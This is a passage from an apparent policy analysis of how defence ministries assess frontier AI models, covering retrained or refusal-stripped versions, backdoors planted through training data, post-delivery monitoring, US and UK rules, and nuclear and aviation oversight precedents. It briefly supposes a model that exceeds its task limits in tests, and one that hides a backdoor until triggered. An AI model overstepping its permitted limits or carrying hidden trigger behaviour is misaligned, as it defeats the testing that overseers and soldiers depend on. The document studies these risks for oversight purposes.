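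The refusal experiments are only weak evidence about behaviour. The drop in the TruthfulQA score shows that an edit aimed at refusals can affect other things, but repeating popular misconceptions is not the same as deceiving an operator. An army could reasonably treat good behaviour in civilian tests as unproven after retraining, and bad behaviour as still likely. For example, if Heron exceeded the limits of its task in the developer's tests, extra training on intelligence reports gives little reason to think it has stopped.

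### Security and monitoring after delivery

A developer's security assessment describes how well it protects the weights on its own servers. Once the army has a copy, a thief could steal the weights from there instead. A classified network may well be harder to break into than a commercial data centre, but the developer's assessment cannot show this. An enemy could, however, capture an edge device that holds the model. FitzGerald and colleagues say that military models need state-of-the-art protection even if their makers trained them only on public data.

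Monitoring depends even more on the arrangement between developer and customer. Suppose Heron's developer accepts in its safety case that filters sometimes fail, because its staff will notice misuse and cut off the account. That argument no longer holds on a network the staff cannot see. The army can monitor its own users, but it then needs people who know what misuse looks like, and someone should test whether they spot it.

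More of the original assessment still applies under OpenAI's cloud arrangement, because the company says it can run and update its own classifiers. But if OpenAI adjusts those classifiers for military work, they may miss things the commercial versions caught, so they also need a new test.

### The case against relying on developers' tests

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that even a perfect capability evaluation of the exact defence version would not show that it is safe to use. Engineers call a system safe for a specific job in a specific setting when it keeps the risk of harm below a level that society has agreed to accept. AI developers use the word differently, usually to mean the model's abilities or its alignment with human intentions, and their general tests include no agreed limit on risk.

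Their example is aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no general test for "vehicles". They argue that, similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles does not show that it can be trusted to identify targets.

Safety engineers have ways to state how much risk of failure they would accept. One four-level scale grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. At the lowest level, a function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times, and at the highest, between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. An army that set a limit like this for Heron would know what it had to prove in testing. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected bodies and the public to help set such limits, because otherwise the companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

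They also point to Gaza, where Israeli forces have used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite evidence that such models do poorly with Arabic. A mistranslation can pass into another system that recommends targets, and the errors accumulate. A test for dangerous abilities would not reveal this problem, because the danger here comes from the model's poor performance.

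This argument is convincing about fitness for purpose, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss capability evaluations, which Khlaaf and Myers West often call speculative. They also say that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the models that devised new techniques to get through AISI's hardest network. They concede that capability evaluations can be constructive if evaluators adapt them to systematic safety thinking. An army needs both capability evaluations and tests of fitness for purpose.

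### Commercial training data as a security risk

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers have concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. Commercial models are trained on huge amounts of personal information, and an army can use what a model has learned about people to help find targets. The army's enemies can do the same, because attackers can sometimes extract training data by querying the model.

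The second danger is sabotage. Developers gather text from the open web, where an adversary can plant material designed to corrupt a model. They also pay large numbers of people to rate answers, and any of these raters could deliberately give bad ratings. Military engineers normally require traceability, a record of every component and who made it, but commercial developers cannot supply such a record for their data. The paper quotes the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

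A model with a hidden backdoor can pass every ordinary civilian test because it misbehaves only when it receives a particular signal. The defence version may then inherit the backdoor. Open weights are of limited help, because inspecting them does not reveal who wrote the training examples. However, the paper's evidence for sabotage consists mainly of demonstrations by researchers. A defence ministry might reasonably accept some of this risk in a model that drafts payroll letters but refuse it in one used for targeting.

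One remedy would be a model that an army trains entirely by itself. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments examine this, but concede that such a model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data. It would also be very expensive.

FitzGerald and colleagues also want purpose-built military models, but for almost the opposite reason. They want to leave out the safety training that causes refusals. Their version might not satisfy Khlaaf and colleagues, because it would replace only the later stages of training. It could still start from a commercial base model and include any sabotage hidden in that model's data.

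### A tested base model as evidence

Supporters of developers' tests can reply that test results for the base model are better evidence than none. An army that knows Heron can break into networks will think harder before connecting it to one. Assessors can also run the same tests on the defence version and compare the scores. A difference suggests what the changes to the model did, and repeating an existing test is usually much cheaper than designing one.

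This reply works well for capability, where most changes leave the warning intact, but badly for safeguards and monitoring, where an old result may describe protections that no longer exist. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that familiar safety language can lead the officials responsible for managing risk to believe that a system meets military standards when it does not. An officer who reads that Heron "passed its safety tests" could easily make that mistake. The old results are therefore better than nothing only if the officer knows which ones no longer apply.

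The table shows how each change affects the developer's results. "Lower bound" means that a dangerous ability probably remains and may have grown.

| Change | Capability | Safeguards | Behaviour | Security and monitoring | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New usage terms only | Holds | Holds, but "misuse" may mean something new | Holds | Holds if the developer keeps the same access | Whether the safeguards match the new terms |
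| Filters changed or removed | Holds if the tests bypassed filters; otherwise a lower bound | Lapses | Mostly holds | Monitoring lapses if it relied on those filters | Misuse by insiders and thieves |
| Refusals reduced by training or editing | Usually a lower bound, but some skills may decline | Lapses | Lapses | Weight security holds; monitoring needs a check | Harmful requests outside military work; accuracy on the army's tasks |
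| Training on military data | Lower bound for related abilities; a reassuring result lapses | Lapses | Lapses | Does not cover the new data | Dangerous abilities, refusals and leaks of secret data |
| Secret documents available during use | Lower bound | Needs a check | Needs a check | Does not cover the documents | Access by users who lack the right clearance; hostile text in the documents |
| New tools or wider network access | Lower bound | Lapses for actions taken through the tools | Lapses | Does not cover the new connections | The whole system, in a contained copy of its real setting |
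| Copy on the army's servers or devices | Holds | Trained refusals hold; the developer's filters may not | Holds if the instructions and tools are the same | Lapses | Protection of the weights, and whether the army's staff notice misuse |
| Use for a new military task | Holds | Needs a check | Needs a check | Holds if the setting is the same | Fitness for that task, against a failure rate set beforehand |

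## Which models and capabilities escape assessment

Critics of defence exemptions sometimes claim that nobody assesses the most dangerous capabilities an armed force acquires. This can mean three things. There may be no assessment, because nobody has tested the model for the capability. There may be no independent assessment, because only the company selling the model and the force that wants to use it have tested it. Or there may be no public assessment, because a capable outsider has tested the model but voters and most legislators cannot see the result. A duty to test would ensure that an assessment exists, but it would not make that assessment independent. Publishing the result would be the wrong remedy if it helped attackers.

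An army can test a model without being legally required to, so the absence of a duty does not prove that the model goes untested. The duty may also be absent for reasons other than a defence exemption. US federal law and British law do not require developers to test even civilian models for dangerous capabilities, so a defence exemption there would change little. Criticism of defence exemptions applies better to the EU and South Korea, which both have such duties.

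### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance". The Biden memorandum's companion governance framework almost certainly no longer applies either. NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but it orders a new policy on the same subject.

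The 2024 memorandum relied on the civilian centre now called CAISI for voluntary tests of frontier models, and told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree about how much NSPM-11 changes this approach. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change. Nguyen slightly overstates the change, because CAISI still tests models under its own agreements with developers.

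The published text of NSPM-11 requires fitness-for-purpose testing but not a capability evaluation. It requires the AI that security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it orders tests of security and functionality. It defines the four standards in terms of performance. Reliability, for example, means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. If Heron sorted intelligence reports well and could also help a novice make a nerve agent, it could still meet all four standards.

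The unpublished parts of NSPM-11 may go further. The memorandum called for a classified annex by 3 September and standard test methods by 3 October. The methods go first to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, and officials will publish them only "where appropriate". A new governance policy, also due by 3 September, was to follow the civilian memorandum M-25-21 as far as appropriate. If it follows M-25-21 closely, it will require testing before high-impact uses, much as the 2024 framework did. But nobody can enforce NSPM-11 in court, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

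Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409, which includes voluntary cyber tests, as a turn toward caution. But the civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which also contained Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, sets a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Like the 30-day reviews under Executive Order 14409, this schedule leaves testers time to repeat existing tests but hardly any to design new ones. The strategy also set up a board that can waive testing and certification requirements unless a statute imposes them.

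The Pentagon has also shrunk its main source of independent testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers and buyers would judge whether it works in combat. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. It oversees major programmes, so the cut matters much more for AI in weapons than for a chatbot on an office network.

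### What the UK Ministry of Defence requires of itself

Britain's internal rules are more detailed, and many of them are public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies mainly to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need. Its examples include target recognition and language models for personnel work. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are outside its scope if their output carries little risk.

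The published volume, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires an ethical risk rating for every use. Uses rated "critical" or "severe" go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants for approval, or exceptionally to ministers, while the organisation that wants the system can approve a "minor" use itself. The rating measures the risk that remains if safeguards work as intended. A team can therefore lower its rating, and the level of approval it needs, by relying on a supplier's filters. The rating rule does not itself require a safeguard evaluation to show that the filters work.

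Other requirements are stricter. The ministry's main organisations must send the same senior official a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Staff must stop using a system that presents unacceptable risks until they can manage the risks. Teams must document the origin of all training data, including data from third parties.

Commercial language models can hardly meet that last requirement, yet the ministry lists them among the AI it expects to use, so teams presumably "tailor" the requirement. JSP 936 allows teams to depart from a rule they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Outsiders cannot see how often this happens. *Supporting Resources*, from a military AI ethics project, notes that Part 2 of JSP 936 is not available to the public, so outsiders cannot read the risk assessment toolkit either.

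There is some evidence that the ministry applies its rules. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, which shows who is accountable but not what the tests found. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds a weakness in monitoring after delivery, because JSP 936 requires staff to monitor performance only "at an appropriate rate", although a system that tested well can fail six months later.

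In October 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, and warned about Britain's reliance on American technology. The ministry's own policy already requires testing, so the demand for testing is most persuasive as a call for a rule that the ministry cannot relax for itself. Later that month, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticised secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors.

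Outside scrutiny may also be shrinking. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021 to provide "scrutiny and challenge". The campaign group Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group, though the new name alone is poor evidence that the group will be less critical. The same article reports that a £100 million taskforce to speed up military AI has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear from the quoted phrase whether those controls include JSP 936, the ministry's main safety policy. If they do, the ministry has exempted its fastest projects from that policy.

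### Four routes into military use

A model's legal duties depend on how it reaches the armed forces. The table's laws on capability and safeguards, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to sufficiently large models. Its rules on fitness for purpose are NSPM-11 in the United States and JSP 936 in Britain.

| Route | Who must assess capability | Who must assess safeguards | Who must assess fitness for purpose | Who sees the results |
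|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, unchanged | The developer | The developer, as part of reducing risk | The armed force, apart from low-risk office tools in Britain | The EU's AI Office can demand the developer's results; the public gets a summary; the force keeps its own |
| Commercial model, altered for defence | The developer if it makes the change, subject to the dispute over the EU exclusion; usually nobody if the force makes it | The same, though JSP 936 also requires new tests after an update | The armed force | The force and perhaps the supplier |
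| Open-weight model | The original developer; usually nobody for the force's own version | The original developer, before release | The armed force | Anyone can test the original; only the force sees its own version |
| Model built only for the military | In the EU, the supplier on a literal reading and nobody on a wider one; in California, the company that trained it | The same | The armed force | The force and the supplier |

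### A commercial model used unchanged

Leading models bought this way do not entirely escape assessment. An army that buys the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra, for example, gets a model whose hacking ability AISI has tested and described in public. Independent assessment is still partial, because outside tests are much stronger for hacking than for chemical or biological weapons. Public assessment is also lacking, because armed forces mostly keep their own tests of fitness for purpose private.

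Some everyday uses may get no fitness test. JSP 936 does not apply when a British officer uses Copilot to tidy meeting notes. It should apply if the officer starts using Copilot to estimate casualties, but someone has to notice that the risk is no longer low.

The Pentagon's separate rules for AI that writes software took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that coding tools for proprietary software need formal cybersecurity approval and must let officials audit their use. People must also review AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. These rules should catch a tool that leaks government code or writes bad code, but they do not test whether the same model could break into a network.

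### A commercial model altered for defence

Public evidence is scarcer for altered models. Anthropic, for example, gave no test results when it announced Claude Gov. The Pentagon does test each new version of Anthropic's model before operational use, but the California court's account of those tests does not show whether the testers look for dangerous capabilities.

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency complains that there is no sophisticated framework for judging frontier models against a mission before they reach the field. His complaint is more about the quality of the government's tests than their absence. He wants testers to score a model statistically for each use and approve it only for that use. This is an opinion piece, but he knows the work from inside an intelligence agency.

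Safeguards are the least certain to be assessed. NSPM-11 does not expressly require anyone to test what a disloyal analyst could get out of a model that refuses less. JSP 936 is stricter, since a team that retrains a model must test its old behaviours as well as its new ones. Those tests should show whether refusals have weakened, provided the team counts refusal as a behaviour worth keeping.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. But if Heron's developer found a dangerous flaw after delivery, it could not repair the army's copy unless officials agreed.

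An assessor also has to know what the supplier changed. Existing contract rules could help, although they serve a different purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that on 20 October the Pentagon issued standard contract wording for checking whether language models meet the administration's principles of truthfulness and neutrality. Under the federal rules behind it, a reseller may have to disclose the filters, instructions and fine-tuning it has added. The same information would let an assessor see whether earlier safety tests covered the version on sale. However, the federal rules do not bind national security systems, where altered models are most likely to run.

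The evidence shows a lack of public assessment on this route and suggests a lack of independent assessment. Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot know whether the final version gets a new capability evaluation.

### An open-weight model

Open weights make independent and public assessment of the original model easier than any other route does, but they do not guarantee that anyone has tested it thoroughly. Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme leaves out open-weight models, and small ones fall below the compute thresholds.

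NSPM-11 expressly directs agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. The Pentagon's September software rules require officials to assess third-party and open-source components for matters such as security, foreign influence and the trustworthiness of the source, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Model weights may not count as components. Even if they do, these checks address sabotage and maintenance, and would not reveal that a trustworthy model from a friendly country could help to design a pathogen.

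In Britain, whoever owns the risk must have enough information about an existing model's assumptions, errors and weaknesses before reusing it. A supplier that builds on open-source software must give "compelling arguments" that the software has not undermined confidence in the result. These duties are sensible, but they depend on what the original developer chose to publish, and that developer may not know that an army is using its model.

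The worst gap is in the version of a downloadable model that an army trains on its own data. No outside developer has a duty to test that version, and outsiders may never learn that it exists, so it may lack any capability assessment. Criminals and foreign armies can already download the original, which limits the danger this gap adds. However, they cannot download any ability the model gained from secret data, and outsiders cannot test that ability.

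### A model built only for the military

Many military-only models do one narrow job. In January 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard, its programme for finding and striking targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. If one of them builds a model that only recognises tanks, the lack of a general capability evaluation hardly matters. It matters far more whether the model mistakes a bus for a tank, and JSP 936 requires the ministry to test that. Legal weapons reviews and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 add further duties, but these apply to weapons rather than to models as such.

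The larger problem for such systems is the independence of their testers. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one Pentagon office is responsible for testing during development and a joint task force for operational testing. The office also recommends investments and is designing a faster way to buy these systems, while the task force also deploys them. Both therefore have reasons to want a system to pass. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

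The critics' strongest example would be a general-purpose model that a defence ministry trained for itself. Such models are probably rare, given the cost of training a leading one, but NSPM-11 lets agencies develop AI internally and orders a plan for highly secure computing centres. It also calls for an AI test range, where officials could choose to run capability evaluations.

A ministry that trained a general model and never supplied it to anyone would have no clear duty under the EU, South Korean or Californian laws to show its test results to an outside assessor. Secrecy makes it impossible to say whether such a model exists or has been tested. Romansky notes that the opacity of AI models encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for policymakers to judge what rival armed forces can do. Secrecy also prevents citizens from judging their own country's tests.

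## Military exemptions in nuclear and aviation safety

Decades before the question arose for AI, lawmakers had to decide whether to exempt military reactors and aircraft from supervision by the civilian regulator. Armed forces used the same dangerous technology as civilians, often in secret. Lawmakers mostly chose to exempt them and set up other arrangements, ranging from an outside adviser to a regulator inside the defence ministry.

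| Field | What the civilian rules leave out | Who oversees it instead | Who can stop unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons plants | Defence facilities of the Department of Energy | The department, with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as adviser | The department, or the President in an emergency |
| US naval reactors | Ship reactors and the sites that support them | A joint programme of the Navy and the Department of Energy | The programme's director |
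| Euratom Treaty | Military uses of nuclear energy | Each member state | Depends on national law |
| British military aircraft | Aircraft on the military register | The Military Aviation Authority, inside the Ministry of Defence | The Authority can order urgent action; the services clear each type for use |

### Weapons plants and an adviser without orders to give

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a power reactor. The commission is a civilian agency that reviews the design, inspects the plant and can shut it down. The Atomic Energy Act does not require this licence for most of the Department of Energy's own facilities, including plants that make nuclear weapons parts, or for reactors that the armed forces acquire for military use. Under the statute reprinted by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023), the Secretary of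 Energy is both "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a National Academies panel examined the reactors that made material for American weapons. It reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems, partly because they had far more technical expertise than its own staff. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary on public health and safety at these plants, according to the board's own history.

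The Board's five members come from civilian life and cannot have significant financial ties to the department or its contractors. They can subpoena witnesses, station inspectors at a plant and obtain classified information, but they cannot order the department to do anything. Their review of a new plant's design is not allowed to delay its construction.

If inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board find that the fire protection in a plutonium building would fail in an earthquake, the Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft recommendation, allows 30 days for comments, and then publishes the final version. The Secretary has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it in writing. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them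 to six congressional committees. For anything accepted, the Secretary must write a plan, normally within 90 days, and carry it out within a year or explain the delay to Congress. If the danger is imminent or severe, the President, rather than the Secretary, decides whether to accept the recommendation.

The Secretary can therefore reject every recommendation, but has to give reasons to the people who control the department's budget. This pressure is limited because classified material stays out of the published documents, and because the Secretary can report that a recommendation is unaffordable or would interfere with the required weapons stockpile.

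The US Department of Energy has often accepted the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's advice but acted on it slowly. In 1994 the Board urged the department to stabilise plutonium and other materials left in unsafe conditions when weapons production stopped. The department agreed, but the work fell so far behind that the Board issued a new recommendation in 2000.

The Board also depends on the department for access, and in 2018 the department issued an order narrowing it. Congress responded in December 2019 by guaranteeing access regardless of the hazard category the department assigns to a plant. The Board and the department must now each report to the congressional defence committees twice a year on every written request that the department refused.

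Congress has not fully solved the problem of vacancies. The Board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, the chair can make recommendations for at most a year, and only if another member agrees. A president who disliked the Board could disable it by not nominating members, though the law requires the president to explain why to the Senate.

### Naval reactors

The Board has no authority over the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Executive Order 12344 of 1982 put them under a single director who is responsible for everything from design to disposal, serves for eight years and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The naval reactor programme asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for advice on new designs but does not need its approval.

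The programme says it has never had a reactor accident, and this record is the best evidence that an armed force can regulate itself well. Outsiders cannot fully check the claim because much of the work is secret, but a serious release of radiation from a ship in a foreign port would be hard to hide.

The weapons plants had the same exemption from civilian licensing as the naval programme but a much worse safety record. A likely reason is that the naval programme employed engineers who understood its reactors at least as well as the companies that built them, while the department's staff depended on their contractors. An army that buys AI models from companies with far more expertise resembles the department in 1987 more than it does the Navy, so the naval record is weak support for letting it assess its own models.

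### The Jason reactor

The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide whether the Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy in the EU but does not mention defence, applies to military reactors. The case concerned Jason, a small reactor that Britain's Ministry of Defence ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996, for training and for research on submarine propulsion. Article 37 of the treaty requires states to give the European Commission general data about their plans for disposing of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate a neighbouring country. Britain refused to provide this data for Jason.

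According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Commission argued in Case C-61/03 that protecting the public from radiation was an indivisible aim and had to cover military sources. Britain replied that the Treaty dealt only with civil uses. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, sided with the Commission except where disclosure would compromise essential security interests.

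The judges disagreed with him and dismissed the case on 12 April 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005). They noted that Euratom had no exceptions to protect national defence, unlike the EC Treaty, which the same states had signed on the same day. The Court concluded that Euratom needed none because it did not apply to military activities. A year later, the Court applied the same reasoning to the repair of a nuclear submarine at Gibraltar.

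No other European duty automatically replaced Article 37. British rules still governed the waste, but neighbouring countries lost the Commission's check on it, which InforMEA describes as a gap in EU safeguards. The Court said the Commission might be able to demand the information under another treaty power, though Nuclear Engineering International noted that the Commission would need support from the Council of Ministers. The case concerned a duty to inform, so it is not evidence that Britain handled the waste badly.

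In the dispute over models in the EU AI Act, a defence ministry might use this reasoning to argue that legislators never meant the Act's chapter on models to cover a model built only for an army, because the chapter has no defence safeguards. The comparison is not close, because the Court relied partly on Euratom's stated commitment to peaceful uses, which has no counterpart in the AI Act. The Act also has an express military exclusion, which Euratom lacked.

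### State aircraft and "due regard"

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation, does not apply to state aircraft. Article 3 defines these as aircraft "used in military, customs and police services". An aircraft's status depends on its use, so an airliner that an air force charters to carry troops can become a state aircraft for that flight and a civil one again afterwards.

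The exemption for state aircraft is conditional. These aircraft may not fly over another country without permission. A government can decide how much risk its own crews accept, but when it writes rules for its state aircraft, it must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

"Due regard" sets no measurable standard, and no international regulator enforces it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. American rules let military aircraft fly some missions without broadcasting their position to nearby aircraft, and the helicopter was not broadcasting that night. But the National Transportation Safety Board also found that the helicopter route, for which the civilian regulator was responsible, ran dangerously close to a runway approach. The exemption removed one layer of protection, but it is far from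 clear that full civilian control would have prevented the collision.

The EU's aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes aircraft "while carrying out" military activities, but lets a member state opt in to the parts it chooses, such as the airworthiness rules without the rules on crews. This suits a small air force that mostly flies ordinary transport aircraft, because it can rely on civilian expertise without being required to. The AI Act's military exclusion has no such option, although a government can still adopt the Act's standards in its own defence rules.

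### Military versions of civil aircraft

Many military aircraft are adapted from civilian designs, much as defence versions of AI models are. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, for example, is a version of the Boeing 767, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified decades earlier. The FAA assessed the changes to the basic aircraft without requiring Boeing to prove the whole design again, and approved them in an amended certificate in 2017. In 2018 it approved the refuelling and military equipment in a supplemental certificate, and the Air Force assessed what civilian rules do not cover. The FAA can certify that an aircraft may safely carry some kinds of military equipment without judging whether that equipment works in combat.

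The Air Force accepted its first KC-46 in January 2019, even though the camera system for guiding the refuelling boom gave operators a distorted view. The civilian certificates were good evidence that the tanker could fly safely, but not that it could refuel another aircraft well. Similarly, a developer's safety tests do not show an army whether a model can perform a military task well.

Keeping the original certificate saves a lot of work, but someone has to assess the changes properly. In Britain, the manufacturer, the ministry and an independent adviser all failed to do so.

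### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died.

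The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct (summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

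The ministry had a good opportunity to find the danger. Regulations introduced in 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an aircraft is safe for a given use in a given setting. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the last. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

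BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how much it had left undone. The project team then wrongly rated the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that with proper care they would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

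He traced much of this to how the ministry organised itself. The body that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and financial targets took priority over safety. The people who judged whether aircraft were safe worked for organisations that also had to keep the aircraft flying and save money. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called for thorough independence in setting safety rules, auditing and enforcement. He quoted the legal adviser to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), who said regulation must be "truly independent of operation".

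Paying an outside adviser had not provided that independence. A defence ministry would repeat the Nimrod arrangement if it relied on a report from Heron's developer that a consultant had approved without studying the tests. But reviewers can work inside the ministry and still be independent. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave's inquiry sat on ministry premises with some seconded staff and no statutory powers, yet it named the people at fault.

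### A regulator inside the ministry

Haddon-Cave proposed an independent authority within the Ministry of Defence, with status comparable to the CAA's, rather than putting military aircraft under the CAA. He kept some self-regulation in the services beneath it. The Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010. It writes the airworthiness rules, audits compliance and can demand immediate action on a fault. Engineers in airworthiness posts can contact it without going through their chain of command.

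Atherton's *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)* (2014) describes a regulator with 250 staff, 60% military and 40% civilian, under a senior officer accountable to the defence secretary. The staff can understand military flying without being responsible for delivering it. The rules also let designated commanders exceed an aircraft's normal limits to meet a specific operational need. So the MAA can regulate safety without deciding whether a mission goes ahead.

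The UK Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists the four that the ministry rejected. The most important would have given the Authority the power to release aircraft for service. The army, navy and air force each kept that power, which leaves the final clearance with organisations that want to use the aircraft.

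Haddon-Cave had also asked for ring-fenced money and staff, which the ministry accepted only in principle. In 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that the Authority had never been fully staffed and was too busy to make full use of the incident reports it collected. The auditors were otherwise mostly positive, finding that commanders understood the Authority's role and recognised its independence. A second audit in 2014 included Britain's civilian aviation and workplace safety regulators as well as American and French military authorities, so outsiders could scrutinise a defence regulator without taking over its job.

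The safety record since then is harder to interpret. In 2016 the ministry grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found faulty wiring. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the Sentry still had insulation of a type that had helped spread the fire on a Swissair airliner in 1998. Aerossurance, a consultancy that sells safety advice, thought this cast some doubt on progress since the Nimrod. The insulation suggests that lessons from civil accidents still reached the military slowly. But the grounding also counts in the new system's favour, because inspectors found the wiring fault before anyone died. Accident figures alone cannot show how much credit the Authority deserves, because the RAF had retired the Nimrod MR2 the month before the Authority opened.

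### From machines to models

These cases are good evidence that people with security clearances can examine and criticise defence activities without taking command of them, but much weaker evidence about how to examine a model.

An inspector can count aircraft and visit reactors. The Safety Board's statute defines the plants it covers, and British military aircraft are listed on a register. A model has no fixed location. An army could copy Heron onto many machines in a day, and no commander could withdraw a stolen copy from use the way he can ground a fleet. The largest models are a partial exception because they need data centres, which an inspector with clearance could visit. Copying also makes testing easier, since identical copies with the same settings and tools should behave alike and testers can learn a lot about all of them from one. Every Nimrod, by contrast, aged differently.

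Aviation safety also depends on knowing what an aircraft is for. An army could write a safety case for using Heron to sort intelligence reports, but not for everything a general model might be asked to do. Airworthiness is therefore a good guide to fitness-for-purpose testing but not to capability evaluation.

Keeping an old certificate and assessing only the changes is also riskier for models than for aircraft. Engineers can usually trace which parts of an aircraft a new pipe affects, though the Nimrod's engineers did this poorly. Changes to a model, such as EdgeRunner's edits to suppress refusals, can have effects that nobody can trace, so an assessor would have to repeat the original tests on the altered model.

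Nuclear and aviation regulators also have a different purpose, which is to prevent accidents, and they do not ask whether a weapon is too powerful for the armed force that owns it. The Safety Board can obtain information about atomic weapons when it needs to, but the safety of those weapons is outside its functions. These precedents therefore give little support for letting an outsider deny an army a dangerous capability. They give more support to duties that protect other people, such as the duty of "due regard" for civil aircraft. For models, such duties would include containing a model during tests and guarding its weights from theft.

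The Safety Board's ordinary procedure would also be too slow for AI. It can take almost two years from draft recommendation to completed repair, even if nobody misses a deadline. That may be tolerable for a building that will stand for decades, but the Pentagon has a 30-day target for deploying new models. An AI overseer on the Board's timetable would often be advising on models the military had already replaced.

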